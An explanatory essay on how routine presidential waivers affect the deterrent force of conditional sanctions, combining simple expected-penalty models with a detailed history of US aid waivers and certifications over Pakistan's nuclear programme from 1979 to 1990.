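# Whether conditional sanctions deter when waivers are routinely granted: the nonproliferation record and AI

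## How a conditional sanction deters, and what a waiver changes

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, aid, finance or property that a government places on a foreign state, company or person to influence its behaviour. Many begin as threats. A *conditional sanction* is a penalty that a government announces in advance and that applies if a named act occurs. For example, a country that tests a nuclear weapon loses American aid. The government that threatens or imposes the penalty is the *sender*, and the state or company that faces it is the *target*. Since the 1970s the United States has used such laws to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons, a policy known as nonproliferation. More recently, American officials and legislators have made similar threats over advanced computer chips and the copying of AI models.

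Most of these laws also let the president grant a *waiver*, a decision not to apply a sanction that the law would otherwise require, and presidents have often done so. Rosenberg and Tama (2019) suggest in *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal* that waiver provisions may weaken deterrence by leading some targets to doubt that the United States would ever apply the penalty. How much they weaken it depends on how often presidents grant waivers, which targets benefit, and what else can prevent a penalty.

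### From the forbidden act to the penalty

Even an "automatic" sanction takes effect only after someone in the government makes a *determination*, the official finding that the forbidden act took place. American nonproliferation laws make this a duty. *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith 2023) explains that once reliable information points to a violation, the president may not simply decline to apply the law. Most of these sanctions are *mandatory*, meaning the penalty must follow the determination unless the president can waive it and does. A *discretionary* sanction only permits officials to punish. Executive Order 12938, for example, lets the secretaries of state and the treasury penalise people and firms that contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but does not require them to.

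Highsmith's survey of the penalties that a country without nuclear weapons would face for seeking them lists some mandatory sanctions that can be waived and some that cannot.

| Forbidden act | Penalty | Can the president waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detonating or receiving a nuclear device (Glenn Amendment) | End of most aid, arms sales, government credit, bank loans to the government and many technology exports | No |
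| Seeking and receiving bomb designs or components (Glenn Amendment) | The same | Yes |
| Material breach of nonproliferation commitments to the United States (Arms Export Control Act) | End of government arms sales and leases | No |
| Detonation, or violation of international nuclear safeguards (Atomic Energy Act) | End of nuclear exports | Yes |
| Detonation, or violation of safeguards (Export-Import Bank law) | End of the bank's support for exports to the country | Yes |

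Highsmith notes that some have called the detonation penalty a "death sentence" because it is so broad and relief would take a new act of Congress.

Waivers are the most visible way to keep a penalty from taking effect, but exemptions and licences can do the same. An *exemption* is written into the rule itself, so nobody has to decide case by case. The Glenn Amendment exempts humanitarian aid and food, and American law once included exemptions just for Pakistan. A *licence* permits an export that the law otherwise prohibits. The Arms Export Control Act penalty in the table stops the American government from selling weapons to the offender, but it does not stop private companies from selling them under licence.

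A sanctions law can also let the president delay the penalty. *Giving Nonproliferation Norms Teeth* (Rydell 1999) recounts the history of the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Act of 1994, which Rydell helped draft as a Senate aide. The bill that Senator John Glenn introduced in 1991 already allowed the president to waive its ban on government purchases from offending firms, to postpone the ban while talking to the foreign government concerned, and to end it after twelve months on certain conditions. It also exempted several types of goods. Critics still later attacked the law as inflexible.

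Finally, officials can avoid making the determination. In April 1998 President Bill Clinton told a group of evangelical leaders that automatic sanctions put "enormous pressure" on the executive branch to "fudge" its evaluation of the facts. According to the *Deseret News* article *Clinton Assails Automatic Sanctions*, he did not know that a reporter was in the room, and he did not say that the administration had fudged anything, though critics had accused it and its predecessors of ignoring obvious violations. Clinton was describing how officials behave when they dislike the consequences of a finding, whereas Highsmith describes what the law requires.

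Targets can make that kind of evasion easier. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes "salami tactics", in which an adversary begins with a violation too small to provoke a response and enlarges it gradually, so that no single step clearly breaks the rule. Rydell recounts that Pakistani officials distinguished between possessing the parts of a bomb and possessing a bomb. The 1994 law left less room for that distinction by also making it an offence to transfer designs and components.

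### Deterring an act and reversing one

Schelling used *deterrence* for threats meant to stop a target from starting something, and coined *compellence* for threats meant to make it undo something it has already done. To deter, the sender makes the threat and waits, hoping never to carry it out, and the target decides whether and when to test it. To compel, the sender usually has to begin the punishment and continue until the target complies, which requires setting a deadline and specifying how much compliance is enough. A demand to dismantle a weapons programme leaves a good deal to negotiate, unlike a demand not to test a bomb, which is easy to understand.

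Rosenberg and Tama think that sanctions are often better suited to deterrence. Their main example is the American and European sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014. These did not make Russia give Crimea back, but they may have helped deter it from pushing deeper into Ukraine. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 weakens this example, since the sanctions can at most have delayed such an attack.

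The distinction matters because a simple count of waivers combines two different uses. When the president waives the penalty for a country that has just tested a bomb, the waiver forgives the act the threat was meant to prevent, and other governments with similar plans can see that. Sanctions may also be lifted because a country that has lived under them for years agrees to give up its programme, in which case the sender is providing the relief it promised.

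### The expected penalty

Some simple arithmetic shows how waivers eat into deterrence. Suppose a target would gain B from the forbidden act. Let C be the cost of the sanction to the target if it arrives in full, d the chance that the sender makes a determination, and w the chance that the president then waives the penalty. The sanction arrives only if the sender makes the determination and does not waive, which has a probability of d(1 − w). Multiplying this by the cost gives the *expected penalty*. A target that weighs only these things refrains if

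B < d(1 − w)C.

In an invented example with arbitrary units, a target would gain 30 (B) from the act and lose 100 (C) from the sanction, and the chance of a determination (d) is 0.6. With no waivers, the expected penalty is 60, twice the gain, and the target refrains. If the president waives one time in five, the expected penalty is 48 and the target still refrains. At a waiver rate (w) of 0.5, the expected penalty is 30, which no longer exceeds the gain, and deterrence fails. In general, the break-even waiver rate is 1 − B/(dC).

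The waiver rate at which deterrence fails differs a great deal between targets. A state that would gain only 10 stays deterred until the president waives the sanction five times in six. A state that would gain 50 is no longer deterred once the rate reaches one in six. A state that would gain 60 or more is not deterred even without waivers, because the chance of escaping a determination is enough to make the violation worthwhile. Governments that believe they need a bomb to survive may well belong in this last group. If they do, the waiver record doesn't affect their decision, and a law without waivers would not deter them either.

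The less visible ways to avoid a sanction fit the same formula. Exemptions, licences and delays lower C, and a carve-out that spares the target half the cost reduces the expected penalty as much as waiving the sanction half the time. Fudged findings lower d, which means that abolishing waivers can weaken deterrence. Suppose the full cost is 100, the chance of a determination is 0.6, and presidents waive the sanction 30 per cent of the time. The expected penalty is 42. If Congress then removes the waiver, officials who can no longer soften the penalty may become more reluctant to find a violation. If d falls to 0.4 as a result, the expected penalty is 40, so the law deters slightly less even though it looks tougher. Clinton's remark is a reason not to assume that d stays constant, but it cannot show how far d falls, because it is one official's testimony and he was lobbying against such laws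 at the time.

### How a target learns from waivers

A target has to estimate w, and the obvious evidence is the sender's past behavior. The simplest method is to divide the number of past waivers by the number of past cases. A target that has seen 2 waivers in 10 cases puts w at 0.2 and expects a penalty of 48. If the next few cases all end in waivers, its estimate of w rises.

| Cases seen | Waivers seen | Estimated w | Expected penalty |
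|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 48 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.47 | 32 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 17 | 9 | 0.53 | about 28 |

After five more waivers in a row, the expected penalty is still just above the target's gain of 30, so the target refrains. The sixth lowers the expected penalty to 30, which leaves the target no reason to hold back, and after the seventh it does better by going ahead. A sender watching only the target's behaviour would see no sign through the first five waivers that the threat was weakening.

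How fast this happens depends on the length of the record. A target that had seen 20 waivers in 100 cases would start from the same estimate of 0.2, but would reach the break-even point only after 60 more waivers in a row. Nuclear cases are rare. Rydell, writing in 1999, counted only two countries that had violated the American law on detonations in the 18 years since its penalties became mandatory. With so few cases, each decision to waive or punish can shift a target's estimate a lot.

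Counting is also a crude way to learn. A target that looked only at the last five cases would expect no penalty after five waivers in a row. If it also considered the reasons for each waiver, it might discount some of them. Suppose that 3 of the 9 waivers in the last row of the table were granted for reasons, such as a war or a financial crisis, that plainly do not apply to the target's own case. Setting those aside leaves 6 waivers in 14 cases, so the target expects a penalty of about 34 and continues to refrain.

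### Waivers for allies and for adversaries

So far the model has used the same w for everyone, which is its most serious simplification, because presidents do not grant waivers at random. Highsmith points out that if an American ally triggered nuclear sanctions, the president might conclude that national or regional security outweighed the concern about proliferation. An adversary has no reason to expect the same leniency, and would be foolish to treat a waiver for an ally as evidence about its own chances of getting one.

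A target that lumps the 17 cases together expects a penalty of about 28. But if 10 of the cases involved allies, 7 involved adversaries, and all 9 waivers went to allies, a target that separates the two groups should expect 60 if it is an adversary, since no adversary has received a waiver, and only 6 if it is an ally. The waivers would then have left the threat against adversaries intact but removed most of the threat against allies. Whether waivers have damaged deterrence therefore depends on who received them and whether the next target resembles those recipients.

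Favours to friendly states can do harm, because some of the states most likely to consider a bomb are among them. Highsmith wrote in response to open discussion of nuclear weapons in South Korea and hints of interest from Saudi Arabia. A record of lenience towards partners would be most relevant to those two governments.

### Assurance, and the case for some waiver power

The model also leaves out what happens to a target that complies. A threat works only if the penalty depends on the target's conduct, so the sender must also give an *assurance*, a credible promise that a target that complies will not be penalized anyway. Schelling's example is a gunman's "One more step and I shoot", which deters only if the listener also believes that stopping will keep them safe. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), from the think tank CNAS, lists assurance as one of three conditions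 for sanctions to deter proliferation, along with a credible threat and a penalty that outweighs the benefits of nuclear weapons. It calls assurance crucial but often overlooked.

Adding assurance to the arithmetic takes one more letter. Let a be the chance that the target suffers the sanction even if it complies. What restrains it is the difference between the two risks, so it refrains only if

B < [d(1 − w) − a]C.

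With w at 0.2, the expected penalty for the act is 48. If the target also sees a one-in-five chance of being punished even if it complies, compliance saves it only 28, less than the 30 it gains from the act. Deterrence then fails even though the sender rarely waives. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that senders often cause this problem themselves, because the steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise not to punish compliance less believable. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma.

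A president who negotiates with a target cannot promise relief if only Congress can lift the penalty, and waiver power eases this problem. According to Rosenberg and Tama, the Obama administration could not offer Iran or Cuba complete relief because Congress would not repeal the main sanctions laws, so both governments conceded less than they might have. Iran did get some relief under the 2015 nuclear agreement, partly through waivers, and CNAS (2017) listed ending those waivers among the ways the United States could bring the sanctions back. A president can use a waiver to deliver promised relief quickly, but a successor can withdraw it just as quickly, so a waiver gives the target some assurance but less than repeal would.

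### Why legislators tie the president's hands

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956) gives the classic reason for a legislature to write a penalty with no waiver: the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. Schelling imagines a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller won't believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit, knowing that the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth. The buyer would therefore refuse to go higher, and the seller must take the offer or lose the sale.

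An automatic sanction deters by taking away the president's choice to be lenient. Once a country has tested a bomb, punishing it may hurt American exporters and strain a useful relationship, and it won't undo the test. The president then has good reason to be lenient, and if the law allows it, the country can foresee this before it tests. Schelling argued that an executive negotiating under a law it cannot change has a firmer position than one that is free to settle. In *The Art of Commitment*, he writes that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone saw an "option" that the American government had neglected to close off.

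The senators behind the 1994 act reasoned similarly. Claiborne Pell, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate in 1992 that the bill's supporters feared any waiver that would let countries believe they could "fool around with the bomb and escape penalties". Glenn complained of a "less than forceful attitude" to enforcing existing laws, and cited past waivers for Pakistan. The administration wanted a waiver for transfers of bomb components and designs, and the two sides compromised. Supplying a component that the recipient was known to need to finish a bomb would count as supplying the bomb, and the president could not waive the penalty. For less critical parts, the president could waive it after a *certification*, a formal statement to Congress that a legal condition holds, in this case that the sanction would seriously harm vital American interests.

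Schelling also saw the weakness in the house-buyer's bet, which is that the seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to release the buyer. A commitment of this kind works only if the third party is hard to reach or persuade. For the president, the third party is Congress, and Schelling's claim about negotiating under a fixed law applied only if Congress clearly would not reconvene in time to change it. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Congress changed the law within months, granting a one-year waiver authority once members realised that the sanctions would devastate American farm exports to the region, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Clinton Seeks Flexibility in Imposing Sanctions*. Even Glenn agreed that the amendment had become obsolete. So the absence of a waiver clause does not make w zero. A target also has to estimate the chance that the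 legislature will relent, which rises with the number of voters the penalty hurts.

Presidents have argued that mandatory penalties can defeat their own purpose. When Clinton vetoed a 1998 bill that would have imposed sanctions over missile technology for Iran, he argued in his *Statement on Returning Without Approval to the House of Representatives Legislation* that the bill would make its own goals harder to reach, because stopping such transfers depends on the cooperation of other governments. Legislators tend to hear such arguments as excuses, particularly after a waiver they disliked. That May, after Clinton waived sanctions on foreign firms doing business with Iran, a Republican House staff member told the *Los Angeles Times*, in *GOP May Retaliate for Waiving of Sanctions*, that there was "absolutely no way" Congress would now give the administration discretion over anything. By that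 autumn, however, Congress had given the administration discretion over sanctions on India and Pakistan.

### Escape clauses that cost something

Escape clauses in trade agreements involve the same tension between firmness and flexibility. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models these clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend a concession without breaking the treaty. In the model, two countries first bargain over the penalty for using the clause, then repeatedly set their trade barriers without knowing how hard their own industries will press for protection in future. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement does little to restrain them. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement. With a moderate penalty, that government can use the clause, accept the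 penalty, and return to compliance with its reputation intact. Governments are also more willing to sign such an agreement because they know they can stay in it through a period of severe domestic pressure.

Rosendorff and Milner note that governments have several ways to escape their trade commitments, some more burdensome than others. Antidumping cases, which are complaints about unfair pricing, serve as an escape clause that does not require a government to compensate its trading partners. The model suggests that presidents would choose among the escape routes in sanctions law in the same way. If Congress makes the waiver burdensome but leaves the standard for determining a violation loose, the easier route is to find no violation.

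Politicians set up central banks to keep inflation low but could, in principle, overrule them at any time. In Lohmann's model in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, a politician appoints a strict central banker and can dismiss them only by accepting a penalty, so the banker gives way only in extreme circumstances. Lohmann's later paper, *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003), traces this penalty to an audience, such as voters or financial markets, that watches the commitment and punishes those who break it. The penalty should be small enough that breaking the commitment is sometimes worthwhile, but large enough that it isn't always.

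An informed audience can also tell a justified exception from a convenient one. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. It explained each miss to specialists who understood the reasons, and its reputation did not suffer. Schelling had similarly observed that a concession in bargaining can expose an earlier commitment as a fraud, so whoever concedes needs an excuse that the opponent will accept. A president who waives for a narrow and believable reason loses less credibility than one who waives routinely, which is the theoretical basis for the target that sets some waivers aside.

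The theory fits sanctions imperfectly. A country that escapes a trade obligation typically compensates the partner it has hurt. A president who waives a nuclear sanction doesn't have to compensate the states that the next bomb will threaten. Any consequences for the president are political and domestic, and Congress may be glad to see farm exports resume. Foreign governments deciding whether to build a weapon also judge the waiver, and they have no interest in weighing the president's reasons fairly. Still, the theory usefully shifts attention from whether a law should contain a waiver to how much a president must give up to use it.

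### The selection effect

It is hard to measure whether waivers have weakened real threats because, as Schelling noted, a threat that works never has to be carried out. The states it deters therefore never appear among the sanctioned cases, a distortion called the *selection effect*. Suppose ten states would gain from 10 to 100 from a bomb, in steps of ten, and each faces an expected penalty of 48. The four with the smallest gains hold back and the other six go ahead. A researcher who studies only those six will find that sanctions failed every time, although the threat stopped four states out of ten. If waivers then lower the expected penalty to 28, the states that would gain 30 and 40 also go ahead. The researcher can easily mistake these two cases for more evidence that sanctions never work, when the waivers caused them. Rydell raises the same problem in defending the 1994 act. A former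 Indian president said that India had prepared a nuclear test in 1983 and shelved it under international pressure, and that the same thing happened in 1995. Those cases are known only because someone later talked about them, and nobody knows how many other governments made the same calculation and kept quiet.

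## Pakistan, 1979–1990: aid continued by waiver and certification

Pakistan's nuclear calculations are better documented than most, because American officials argued about them in writing and the US government later declassified many of the memoranda. In the 1970s Pakistan began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that splits most easily. Power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent or less, while bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Under American law, Pakistan should have lost its American aid because of the programme. The United States did cut off aid in 1979, but it resumed aid at a much higher level two years later and continued it until October 1990.

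### Four amendments and their ways out

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Many in Congress thought President Gerald Ford had responded too weakly, and they worried about Pakistan's purchases of nuclear technology, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission*. Congress therefore passed the Symington Amendment in 1976 and the Glenn Amendment in 1977, and set out the terms of both in the *International Security Assistance Act of 1977*. In 1985 it added the Solarz and Pressler Amendments through *Public Law 99-83*.

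| Amendment | What stopped aid | How the president could keep aid flowing |
|---|---|---|
| Symington | Supplying or receiving enrichment technology without international safeguards | Certify that a cut-off would seriously harm vital American interests, and that the country had given reliable assurances it would not develop nuclear weapons |
| Glenn, on reprocessing | Supplying or receiving technology to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel | Certify that a cut-off would seriously harm nonproliferation goals or endanger the common defence |
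| Glenn, on testing | Detonation by a country that is not a recognised nuclear power | The same certification until 1981. After that, a delay of up to 30 days, then a waiver only if Congress voted to allow one |
| Solarz | Illegally exporting American goods that would help significantly to make a bomb, or trying to, if the president determined that they were meant for one | The same certification as for reprocessing |
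| Pressler (Pakistan only) | The absence of a yearly certification | Certify that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one |

The Pressler Amendment had no waiver, and it stopped aid unless the president signed a certification every year, whereas the Solarz Amendment let aid continue until the president found a violation. Its wording was narrow, even though the annual requirement made it look like the strictest of the four. A country could enrich uranium to bomb grade and make every part of a weapon, and still satisfy the amendment as long as it did not assemble them. Glenn and others had wanted the president to certify that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House and its allies in Congress won the weaker version, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era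 Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, a collection of declassified papers.

### From cut-off to waiver, 1979–1981

President Jimmy Carter cut off aid under the Symington Amendment in April 1979, after the United States discovered the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Pakistan had built it with the help of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had stolen centrifuge plans while working in the Netherlands.

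The cut-off did not stop work on the plant, and American officials soon lost hope that it would. A State Department cable of June 1979 in the Wilson Center collection described the policy as having "reached a dead end". In September Anthony Lake, the department's head of policy planning, listed several options, including a waiver of the Symington Amendment in exchange for an understanding that Pakistan would not test a device or pass on its technology. The idea of waiving the penalty therefore came before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, though it is usually attributed to the invasion.

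The invasion made the waiver urgent because Pakistan bordered Afghanistan and was the main route for American help to the Afghan resistance. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reportedly told him on 26 December that American security policy could not "be dictated by our nonproliferation policy". In January 1980 Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being.

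*Public Law 97-113* (1981) let the president waive the Symington Amendment for Pakistan until 30 September 1987 if he found that aid was in the national interest. He no longer had to certify that Pakistan had given reliable assurances that it would not build a bomb. Congress then funded a six-year programme of economic and military aid worth $3.2 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts yearly aid in the 1980s at about $600 million.

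The same law made the penalty for a nuclear test harder to waive. Until then the president could waive it on his own authority, but now he needed a vote of Congress after 30 days. Together, the two changes made it fairly clear to Pakistan that it would not lose American aid over enrichment but probably would over a test. When Senator Mark Hatfield asked how the administration would react to a test, Secretary of State Alexander Haig replied that "in all probability" it would cut off assistance.

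Officials did not expect the aid to end the programme. In March 1981 the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that "Pakistan will not give up this program" and saw only some chance of persuading it not to conduct a test. A waiver granted with that expectation differs from one granted by a president who has been deceived. The Reagan administration had already reduced its aim from stopping the bomb to stopping a test, though it still tried to block Pakistan's foreign purchases.

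### Limits without stated penalties, 1982–1986

In the spring of 1982 American diplomats and intelligence officers found Pakistani agents trying to buy metal hemispheres of the kind used in nuclear explosives. President Ronald Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler. Zia told Walters privately that the American information must be right, then called it a "total fabrication" in his written reply. In November George Shultz, the new secretary of state, wrote to Reagan of "overwhelming evidence that Zia has been breaking his assurances".

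Reagan met Zia in December 1982 and listed acts that Pakistan must avoid, including assembling or testing a nuclear device, transferring bomb technology, violating international safeguards and extracting plutonium outside safeguards. In 1984 his administration decided to add enrichment above 5 per cent, but officials disagreed over how plainly to state the penalty. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) reproduces the drafts and memoranda. The Pentagon preferred to warn of the "gravest impact" on relations. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised on nonproliferation, wanted to threaten an end to aid. Its director, Kenneth Adelman, warned Reagan that vaguer language might lead Zia to expect aid "even if he begins in effect to stockpile nuclear weapons".

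In his September 1984 letter to Zia, Reagan listed enrichment above 5 per cent among the forbidden acts but did not explicitly threaten to cut aid. In his November reply, Zia assured Reagan that Pakistan would do nothing to embarrass his administration, but he did not mention the 5 per cent limit.

Adelman had also told Reagan that aid could not realistically continue if Pakistan crossed the line, because Congress would move "overwhelmingly" to end it. By June 1986 he was reporting that Pakistan had enriched uranium to a level high enough for one or more bombs, but aid continued for another four years. Even Adelman, who followed the issue closely and wanted the penalty imposed, had overestimated the chance of it, so Zia had little reason to fear it more than he already did.

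When Pakistan's prime minister, Muhammad Khan Junejo, visited Washington in July 1986, Adelman wanted to halt action on arms sales and give Pakistan a "stark choice" between enrichment and aid. The State Department's briefing book suggested a milder message, that the next Pressler certification would be "very problematic" without quiet restraint at Kahuta. Junejo publicly reaffirmed the 5 per cent limit. Reagan issued the certification that autumn, although his officials still had no evidence that Pakistan was keeping to the limit. The same briefing book estimated that Kahuta could supply several bombs a year at full capacity, but concluded that Pakistan did not possess one, and the amendment's test covered only possession.

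Certification also gave the administration a reason not to want the truth from Pakistan. According to the Wilson Center, officials feared that if Pakistan admitted what its nuclear programme was for, Reagan could no longer certify and aid to the Afghan resistance would suffer. In the spring of 1987 Richard Murphy, the assistant secretary of state for the region, worried that Zia was nearing a threshold he could not cross without "blatantly violating his pledge not to embarrass the President". By then the threat to cut off aid depended more on what became public than on what Pakistan did at Kahuta.

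### The Pervez affair

In July 1987 customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born businessman living in Canada. He had tried to buy 25 tons of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in centrifuges that enrich uranium, and some beryllium, a metal used in bombs. He had also offered a customs official a bribe to get an export licence. Solarz's amendment, written for cases like this, treated smuggling by anyone acting for a country, or in its interests, as smuggling by the country itself.

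The memoranda in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) show that officials first disagreed about the determination, and no penalty was due until it was made. Within days of the arrest, Norman Wulf, a lawyer at the arms control agency, thought the facts met the terms of the amendment. State Department lawyers wanted more evidence and asked whether the president could wait for the trial, since acting sooner might prejudice it. Solarz objected that Congress had meant the president to act on a preponderance of the evidence, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

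Adelman feared that the lawyers would find a way around the amendment. He argued in his memorandum of 23 July, *The Pakistani Procurement Cases*, that Pakistan was already violating the limit on enrichment and that another failure to act would further damage "presidential credibility". He wanted Reagan to cut off aid under the Solarz Amendment, then offer a waiver only if Pakistan stopped its illegal purchases and accepted a verifiable halt to enrichment above 5 per cent.

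The State Department argued for continuing aid because of the war in Afghanistan. In talking points for Congress, it warned that a hasty response would weaken Reagan's position in talks with the Soviet Union, which had reached "a critical stage". Moscow would have less reason to settle if it doubted that Washington could work with Pakistan. Representative James Leach told a House hearing that the Solarz Amendment put so much pressure on the administration that a national security waiver was "virtually inevitable", and he suggested a partial aid cut instead. A smaller penalty would have done less harm to U.S. interests, so Pakistan might have found the threat easier to believe.

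In August Michael Armacost, the under secretary of state for political affairs, went to Islamabad and told Zia American information showed enrichment above 90 per cent. Zia laughed off the charge and said the United States would "have to accept my word", but he promised to prevent illegal purchases in America.

Congress let the Symington waiver lapse on 30 September, which temporarily stopped new commitments of aid. In November, Adelman asked Reagan to hold back the Pressler certification and use the pause to press Pakistan. Shultz recommended certifying at once. On 17 December, the day a jury convicted Pervez, Reagan certified to Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. He argued that aid was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring one.

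The trial made the smuggling network's connection with Pakistan's government hard to deny. Morton Abramowitz, the State Department's intelligence chief, advised in *Pakistan—Pervez Case and Solarz Amendment* (1987) that the network could not exist without official "approval, protection, and funding". Wulf, by then the arms control agency's acting director, urged Armacost to invoke the amendment to "send the right message to potential proliferants and to Zia", and to waive it later if Pakistan changed its conduct.

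In *Presidential Determination No. 88-5 of January 15, 1988*, Reagan found that Pakistan had meant to use the smuggled goods to make a nuclear explosive device. In the same document, he certified that withholding aid because of this would seriously harm American nonproliferation objectives and jeopardise the common defence, and he waived the Symington Amendment until 1 April 1990. The decision released $480 million, the start of a six-year package worth $4.2 billion, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Reagan Agrees to Continued Aid to Pakistan*. Glenn called the decision "a severe blow to nuclear nonproliferation".

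The White House argued that cutting off aid would harm American strategic interests, destabilise South Asia and probably fail to achieve what the amendments' sponsors wanted (Reagan Library, 1988). It added that Pakistan continued to honour "crucial nonproliferation criteria" and had promised to tighten its procurement rules. The Solarz waiver applied only to past conduct, so another smuggling case would require another decision. Congress had also shortened the Symington waiver to about two and a half years from the six Reagan had proposed.

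If the White House was right that a cut-off would not stop Pakistan, the waiver gave up little in Pakistan itself. It could still do harm elsewhere, which was Wulf's point about other potential proliferators, and the White House statement did not address that risk. The waiver also removed the leverage that Adelman and Wulf had wanted to use. Pakistan had made its promises on procurement before the decision, and once Reagan signed the waiver, Pakistan had to do nothing more to escape the penalty for the Pervez case.

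### The certification that failed

Soviet troops left Afghanistan in 1989. That June, the United States relieved Pakistan of its pledge on enrichment, according to a *Washington Post* headline that Glenn placed in the Senate record. In a Senate speech that November, *Nuclear Arms Race in South Asia*, Glenn said that Pakistan had violated the pledge.

The Pressler certifications continued under President George H. W. Bush, but the Congressional Research Service notes that each was more carefully limited than the last. According to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000), Bush could not certify in October 1990 that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Most economic aid and all military aid stopped. Rydell counts five presidential waivers between 1982 and 1990 that had delayed the cutoff.

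The following table sets the decisions on aid beside what American officials knew or believed about the programme at the time.

| Year | Decision on aid | State of the nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Carter cuts off aid | Pakistan is building an enrichment plant at Kahuta |
| 1981 | Congress allows a Symington waiver until September 1987 and funds $3.2 billion over six years | Pakistan can probably build a workable device, but is unlikely to have enough bomb material for a test until 1983 |
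| 1982 | Aid continues, and Reagan names forbidden acts | Agents seek metal hemispheres for a device |
| 1984 | Reagan adds the 5 per cent limit without an explicit threat | An agent tries to smuggle krytrons, switches that can trigger a bomb, out of Houston |
| 1985 | Congress passes the Solarz and Pressler amendments | An intelligence source reports that Pakistan made a weapon in October, which analysts try to confirm |
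| 1986 | Reagan certifies that Pakistan has no device | Uranium is enriched enough for one or more devices |
| 1987 | The Symington waiver lapses, and Reagan certifies again | Enrichment exceeds 90 per cent |
| 1988 | Reagan waives both the Solarz and Symington penalties, releasing $480 million | Reagan formally finds that Pakistan sought American goods for a bomb |
| 1990 | Bush cannot certify, and the cut-off follows | The administration can no longer say that Pakistan lacks a device |

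Aid therefore continued while Pakistan took almost every step from a bomb design to the material for a bomb. For most of the decade, Pakistan lost no aid when it exceeded the limits Washington had set. This sequence alone does not prove that the waivers caused Pakistan's progress, since it had begun enriching uranium before it received any of them.

### What Pakistani leaders could have concluded

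The declassified American files contain no direct testimony from Zia or his ministers about what they learned from the waivers. The closest evidence is Adelman's warning in June 1986 that mere talk was reinforcing Zia's belief "that he can lie to us with impunity". But Adelman was guessing at Zia's beliefs, and he wanted a tougher policy.

Zia's behaviour partly supports the guess. He repeated his denials after Americans had shown him drawings of bomb designs, and he laughed at the charge of 90 per cent enrichment. He acted like a leader who did not expect to lose his aid over enrichment. He may also have known how much a cut-off would harm American interests. When Solarz visited Pakistan in May 1986, Australian and British diplomats suggested that, without American aid, Pakistan would seek its own accommodation over Afghanistan, presumably with Moscow.

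Yet Pakistan did make some concessions when its aid looked to be in real danger. After the Pervez arrest, its government promised new rules on buying nuclear goods, delayed showing them to the American embassy, and eventually handed over some documents. Abramowitz acknowledged that Pakistan had taken some steps to restrict purchases in the United States. The concessions were modest and did not stop enrichment, but they came while Congress was angry and the Symington waiver was running out.

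When Washington imposed sanctions in 1990, Pakistani commentators said it did so because the Soviet withdrawal had made their country dispensable. This suggests they thought the earlier waivers had depended on Pakistan's usefulness against the Soviets. The American government denied the charge. The commentators had a good argument, since American officials had known about weapons-grade enrichment for years and had done nothing comparable. But the legal test was whether Pakistan possessed a device, and the administration could reply that Pakistan now had one.

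A Pakistani planner who shared the commentators' view would have judged the risk of sanctions by how much Washington needed Pakistan in Afghanistan. The planner would have expected this protection from sanctions to weaken when the Soviet army left, and so would have had reason to get as far as possible with the bomb before then. No document shows that anyone in Islamabad planned this way, but the incentive to hurry is a drawback of waivers tied to a temporary need.

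### Would fear of India have produced the bomb anyway?

Much evidence supports the White House's claim that cutting off aid would not stop Pakistan. Pakistan had lost a war to India in 1971, and India tested a nuclear device three years later. In 1983 the State Department's intelligence bureau summarised a study by Stephen Cohen, a political scientist who had visited Pakistan three times. Cohen found a growing consensus among Pakistani officers for a small nuclear arsenal. They did not like nuclear weapons, but thought that their tanks and aircraft could no longer deter an Indian attack and that nuclear weapons could. Zia gave Reagan a similar reason in 1984, when he wrote that India's refusal of mutual inspections made him doubt the value of "unilateral gestures".

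For a government with these fears, the gain from a bomb may have exceeded any penalty that Washington could threaten. Carter's cut-off of American aid in 1979 did not halt the programme, as the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) records. Nor did the cut-off in 1990 lead Pakistan to give up its weapons capability. It tested nuclear devices in May 1998, the same month as India.

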